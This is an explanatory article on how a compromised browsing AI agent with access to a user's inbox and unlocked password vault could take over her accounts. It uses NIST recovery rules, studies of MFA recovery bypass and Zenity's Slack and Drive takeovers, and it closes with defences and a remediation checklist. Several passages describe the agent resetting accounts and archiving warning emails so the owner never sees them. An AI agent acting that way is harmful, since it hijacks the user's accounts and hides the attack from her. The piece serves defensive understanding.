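Stricter checks annoy some users. In *Passkeys*, a thread on Bitwarden's forum, users asked to turn off a prompt for the master password at passkey sign-ins, and someone replied that Bitwarden planned to withdraw the prompt and redesign it. Yet Bitwarden requires verification for passkeys that open Bitwarden itself, where a mistake would expose the whole vault. Marta could likewise use stricter checks for her mailbox and bank by keeping those passkeys on a hardware key or in a manager that checks her fingerprint each time.

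### The weakest way back in

A strong factor protects an account only if every other way in is about as strong. If an account has several ways in, and an attacker has an independent chance p₁, p₂, … of getting through each, then

P(takeover) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

which is never lower than the largest of the individual chances. Suppose that a shop adds passkeys, which an attacker defeats 0.01% of the time, and keeps its email reset, which fails 1% of the time (invented figures). The total is about 1.01%. Making the passkey perfect would bring it down only to 1%.

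Suppose that Marta has 60 accounts, in four groups:

| Accounts | What a reset requires | Agent in the inbox | Agent in the inbox and unlocked vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Email | Reached | Reached |
| 12 | Email and an authenticator code kept in the vault | Safe | Reached |
| 5 | Email and an authenticator code on a phone | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | A passkey, with no email fallback | Safe | Safe |
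| **Accounts reached** | | **40** | **52** |

With her inbox alone, the agent can get into 40 of her 60 accounts. An unlocked vault adds the 12 whose authenticator keys she stores there, leaving 8 it can't get into. Adding a hardware key to one of the 40 wouldn't change its row in the table unless the shop also let her turn off email reset. Moving the 12 authenticator keys to her phone would reduce the total in the last column from 52 to 40.

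Two assumptions may understate her risk. If her three passkeys are in an extension that accepts a click, the total could rise to 55. Signing out of webmail would close the inbox route but not the vault route, because the vault also holds the passwords for most of the 40.

### What NIST requires

NIST bars email as a second factor because a mailbox may need only a password to open, and because an attacker may intercept or reroute the message. NIST had thieves in mind, but the first reason applies even more strongly to an agent inside the browser, which doesn't need the password.

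The ban doesn't cover recovery codes. A service may send these by email, and an emailed code may stay valid for 24 hours, compared with ten minutes for one sent by text. How much someone can do with an emailed code depends on the account's authenticator assurance level. Level 1 can use a single factor, level 2 needs two, and level 3 needs a cryptographic key that can't leave its device.

| Highest level the account supports | What recovery requires | What an agent with inbox and vault could supply |
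|---|---|---|
| 1 | One recovery code, which may come by email | The emailed code |
| 2 | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code and a working authenticator, or a repeat of the original identity check | The emailed code, with a saved code or a password from the vault |
| 3 | The same, or a biometric comparison if the service first checked the person's identity on site | The same as at level 2, but not the biometric comparison |

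Marta's shop asks for one emailed code or link, which NIST allows at level 1. Level 2 stops an agent that has only the inbox, but not one that also has the vault. Even if Marta keeps her saved recovery codes offline, as NIST advises, that agent could combine the emailed code with the account's password from the vault.

A service may also let Marta name a trusted person to receive the code for her. This helps only if that person phones her with it, because a code forwarded by email still ends up in her inbox.

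NIST's notification rules would protect against the inbox route better than its rules on codes. They require a service to support at least two notification addresses and to send a notice of every recovery to all of them, ordinarily excluding postal addresses. If the only non-postal address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. Marta would then learn of the reset somewhere the agent can't remove the notice, although a letter may arrive days after the attack.

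These rules are written for government services. A shop can ignore them.

### How large sites run recovery

Many sites remove a second factor for anyone who can read the owner's email. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, opened accounts on 71 sites, turned on a second factor, waited a week and asked to get back in without it. They usually told support staff they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet. They recovered 37 accounts, 26 of them with only access to the mailbox. Four sites let them in immediately, without asking anything.

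Six of the 71 sites used email as the second factor. At 20 of the other 65 (31%), access to the mailbox was enough to get past the second factor. If the same share held for the 17 accounts on which Marta uses an authenticator code, an attacker in her inbox could bypass the code on about five of them and so get into about 45 accounts instead of 40.

That estimate is rough because the researchers picked some of the sites for their unusual procedures and tested new, free accounts with almost nothing in them. Some support teams argued that letting someone into an empty account did no harm, so they might be stricter about an account with ten years of orders. Others refused, saying the owner of an empty account could open a new one. Ten sites refused outright without the agreed factor, and 13 asked for identity documents or similar papers, which the researchers declined to send. The tests date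 from 2022, and sites may have become stricter since.

Some large companies adjust account recovery to the apparent risk, making it harder when the browser, network address or other details of a request don't match the account's history. This doesn't protect Marta from a browsing agent in her own browser, because the details of its requests do match.

Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, tested how Google's account recovery treated known and unknown browsers in 2021 and 2022. If the account had a recovery email and no second factor, a user with a known browser and network address only had to verify the email. In an unknown browser, Google first asked about an old password, though the user could skip the question. If the account had a phone number as its second factor, a user in a known browser who had lost access to the mailbox could confirm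 the phone, register a new email address and receive a reset there after 48 hours. The same user couldn't recover the account from an unknown browser.

When recovery failed, Google advised the researchers to try again from a device and Wi-Fi network they had used before. That is sensible advice for an owner, but an agent inside the owner's browser already meets both conditions.

The researchers also tested four other services, comparing an ordinary browser with Tor, a browser that hides the user's location and often arouses suspicion. LinkedIn added a CAPTCHA for Tor users, and Amazon did so for one older account, while Dropbox and GOG treated both browsers alike. At all four, recovery ended with a code or link sent by email. The CAPTCHAs made that message harder to request, but requesting it is already the easiest step for an attacker using the inbox route.

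### What sites and employers can change

Before changing the password, email address or second factor, a site can require fresh authentication, a new proof of identity from a user who is already signed in. This helps only if the agent can't supply the proof. When 1Password's settings page required the current password, the extension filled it in. According to Google's *Sign in with a passkey instead of a password*, users can confirm sensitive changes with a passkey, which works well if using the passkey requires a fingerprint or a PIN. Similarly, NIST requires a user adding an authenticator to first sign in at the highest authentication level the account supports or the highest at which the new authenticator will work, whichever is lower. Under that rule, an attacker's agent couldn't add a new passkey to a two-factor account with only a password.

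Waiting periods give the owner time to object. In three of the recoveries that Amft and colleagues completed, the site disabled the second factor after 3 to 14 days and sent several warnings in the meantime. Suppose that Marta has an independent 30% chance each day of noticing a warning (an invented figure). Over three days she notices with a probability of

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%,

and over fourteen days it is more than 99%. But the warnings in the study went to the main email address. If an agent in that mailbox archives each one as it arrives, her chance is close to zero however long the site waits. A text or a notification in the site's phone app would restore the benefit.

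A wait of several days is too long for resetting a forgotten shop password, but it suits rarer steps, such as removing a second factor or changing the recovery address. A site could skip the wait for an owner who confirms with a hardware key.

Sites can also tie a reset link to the browser that requested it, though of the measures here, this one protects least against a browsing agent. When someone asks for a reset, the server sets a cookie in that browser, and later rejects the link in any other. This stops an agent that requests the reset in Marta's browser and sends the link to an attacker. It doesn't stop an agent that opens the link itself in Marta's browser, where the cookie is. It also fails if the attacker requests the reset from their own computer and needs the agent only to pass on the link, much as in Zenity's takeover of a Slack account. It would also frustrate people who ask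 for a reset on a laptop and read their mail on a phone.

Employers can use single sign-on to take recovery out of email. A locked-out employee goes to an administrator, who can check the employee's face or call a number already on file. This works only if a second person is involved. In two of the recoveries by Amft and colleagues, the site asked the account's owner to approve a team member's request, but the researchers were the only members, so both messages went to the same address and they approved their own requests.

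### An agent with its own identity

All these measures try to distinguish the user from an agent using the user's session. In the Tom's Guide interview, Rishi Bhargava of Descope objects to agents using that session in the first place, saying they are "coming in through the window instead of the front door". He wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, so that a website can recognise it and apply suitable limits.

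The usual mechanism for this is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. Marta approves the request at the service, which then gives the agent an access token, a string that stands for a list of permitted actions and usually expires. If the shop's token covers only reading orders, the shop's server will refuse to change her email address, whatever text the agent has read. Marta can withdraw the token without changing her password. Under NIST's rules, a site must not treat a token as a sign that the user is present unless something else shows it, so a token can't replace fresh authentication.

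The service, rather than the browser, enforces this hard limit. The limit separates what Marta is allowed to do from what she has asked the agent to do, which a logged-in session does not.

Permission to read mail normally includes password reset messages, so narrow permissions don't prevent account takeover through the inbox unless the mail provider also withholds those messages from the agent.

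Workplace software has been the first to give agents their own sign-in. On 24 August 2026 Okta (2026), which sells sign-in systems to companies, announced the general release of Agent SSO. An agent that supports Cross App Access, an open protocol that extends OAuth, is listed in a company's directory alongside its human employees. Okta issues the agent short-lived tokens in place of stored credentials, and administrators set its access centrally. Cross App Access is also an official extension of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software.

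Okta says more than 20,000 customers use the product that now includes Agent SSO, but that figure doesn't measure how many have turned it on. Its list of 14 ready-made connections includes Claude, Slack, Notion and Figma, but no bank, shop or webmail provider. An employee can also keep using a browsing agent in a logged-in Chrome profile, where the token's limits don't apply. For Marta's 60 accounts, this approach is still mostly a proposal.

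### Repairing the damage

If Marta suspects a takeover, she should first stop the agent and move to a device or browser profile it has never used. Otherwise it may read the new codes as they arrive. The order in which she then secures her accounts matters, because an attacker who still controls some accounts can use them to retake others.

1. **Email.** If she started with the shops and spent five minutes on each of the 52 exposed accounts, the work would take more than four hours, and an attacker in her mailbox could reset the first 40 again while she was busy with the rest. She should change the mailbox password, remove recovery addresses and phone numbers she doesn't recognise, and delete any forwarding rules, which keep working after a password change. If the attacker may have the vault, she should write the new password on paper for now. Saving it in the vault could hand it straight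 over.

2. **Sessions.** Next she should sign out every device, beginning with the mailbox, and disconnect apps she doesn't need. A new password doesn't always end existing sessions, and NIST warns that access tokens can remain valid long after the session has ended. In Zenity's attack on Google Drive, the files stayed shared with the attacker's account, so she should check sharing settings too.

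3. **The vault.** If the agent may have opened it, she needs a new master password and, with 1Password, a new Secret Key. She should then remove unfamiliar devices from the account. If the old master password no longer works, someone may have changed it, and she has to go through the company's own recovery process.

4. **The remaining accounts.** She should begin with those that hold money or open other accounts, such as banks, her employer's sign-in and any "sign in with" provider. Changing the password isn't enough if the attacker has copied an authenticator key, because the key will go on producing valid codes. She has to set up the authenticator again so that the site issues a new one, and replace any recovery codes she had saved. She should also look for passkeys, phone numbers and email addresses that she didn't add.

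Sites can make the last step easier. NIST requires services to suspend a compromised authenticator promptly and to record when each authenticator was added to an account. It also recommends recording details of the source, such as the network address. But if the agent did the work in Marta's own browser, the recorded address will be hers, and she may have to rely on the time of the change and her memory of that day.
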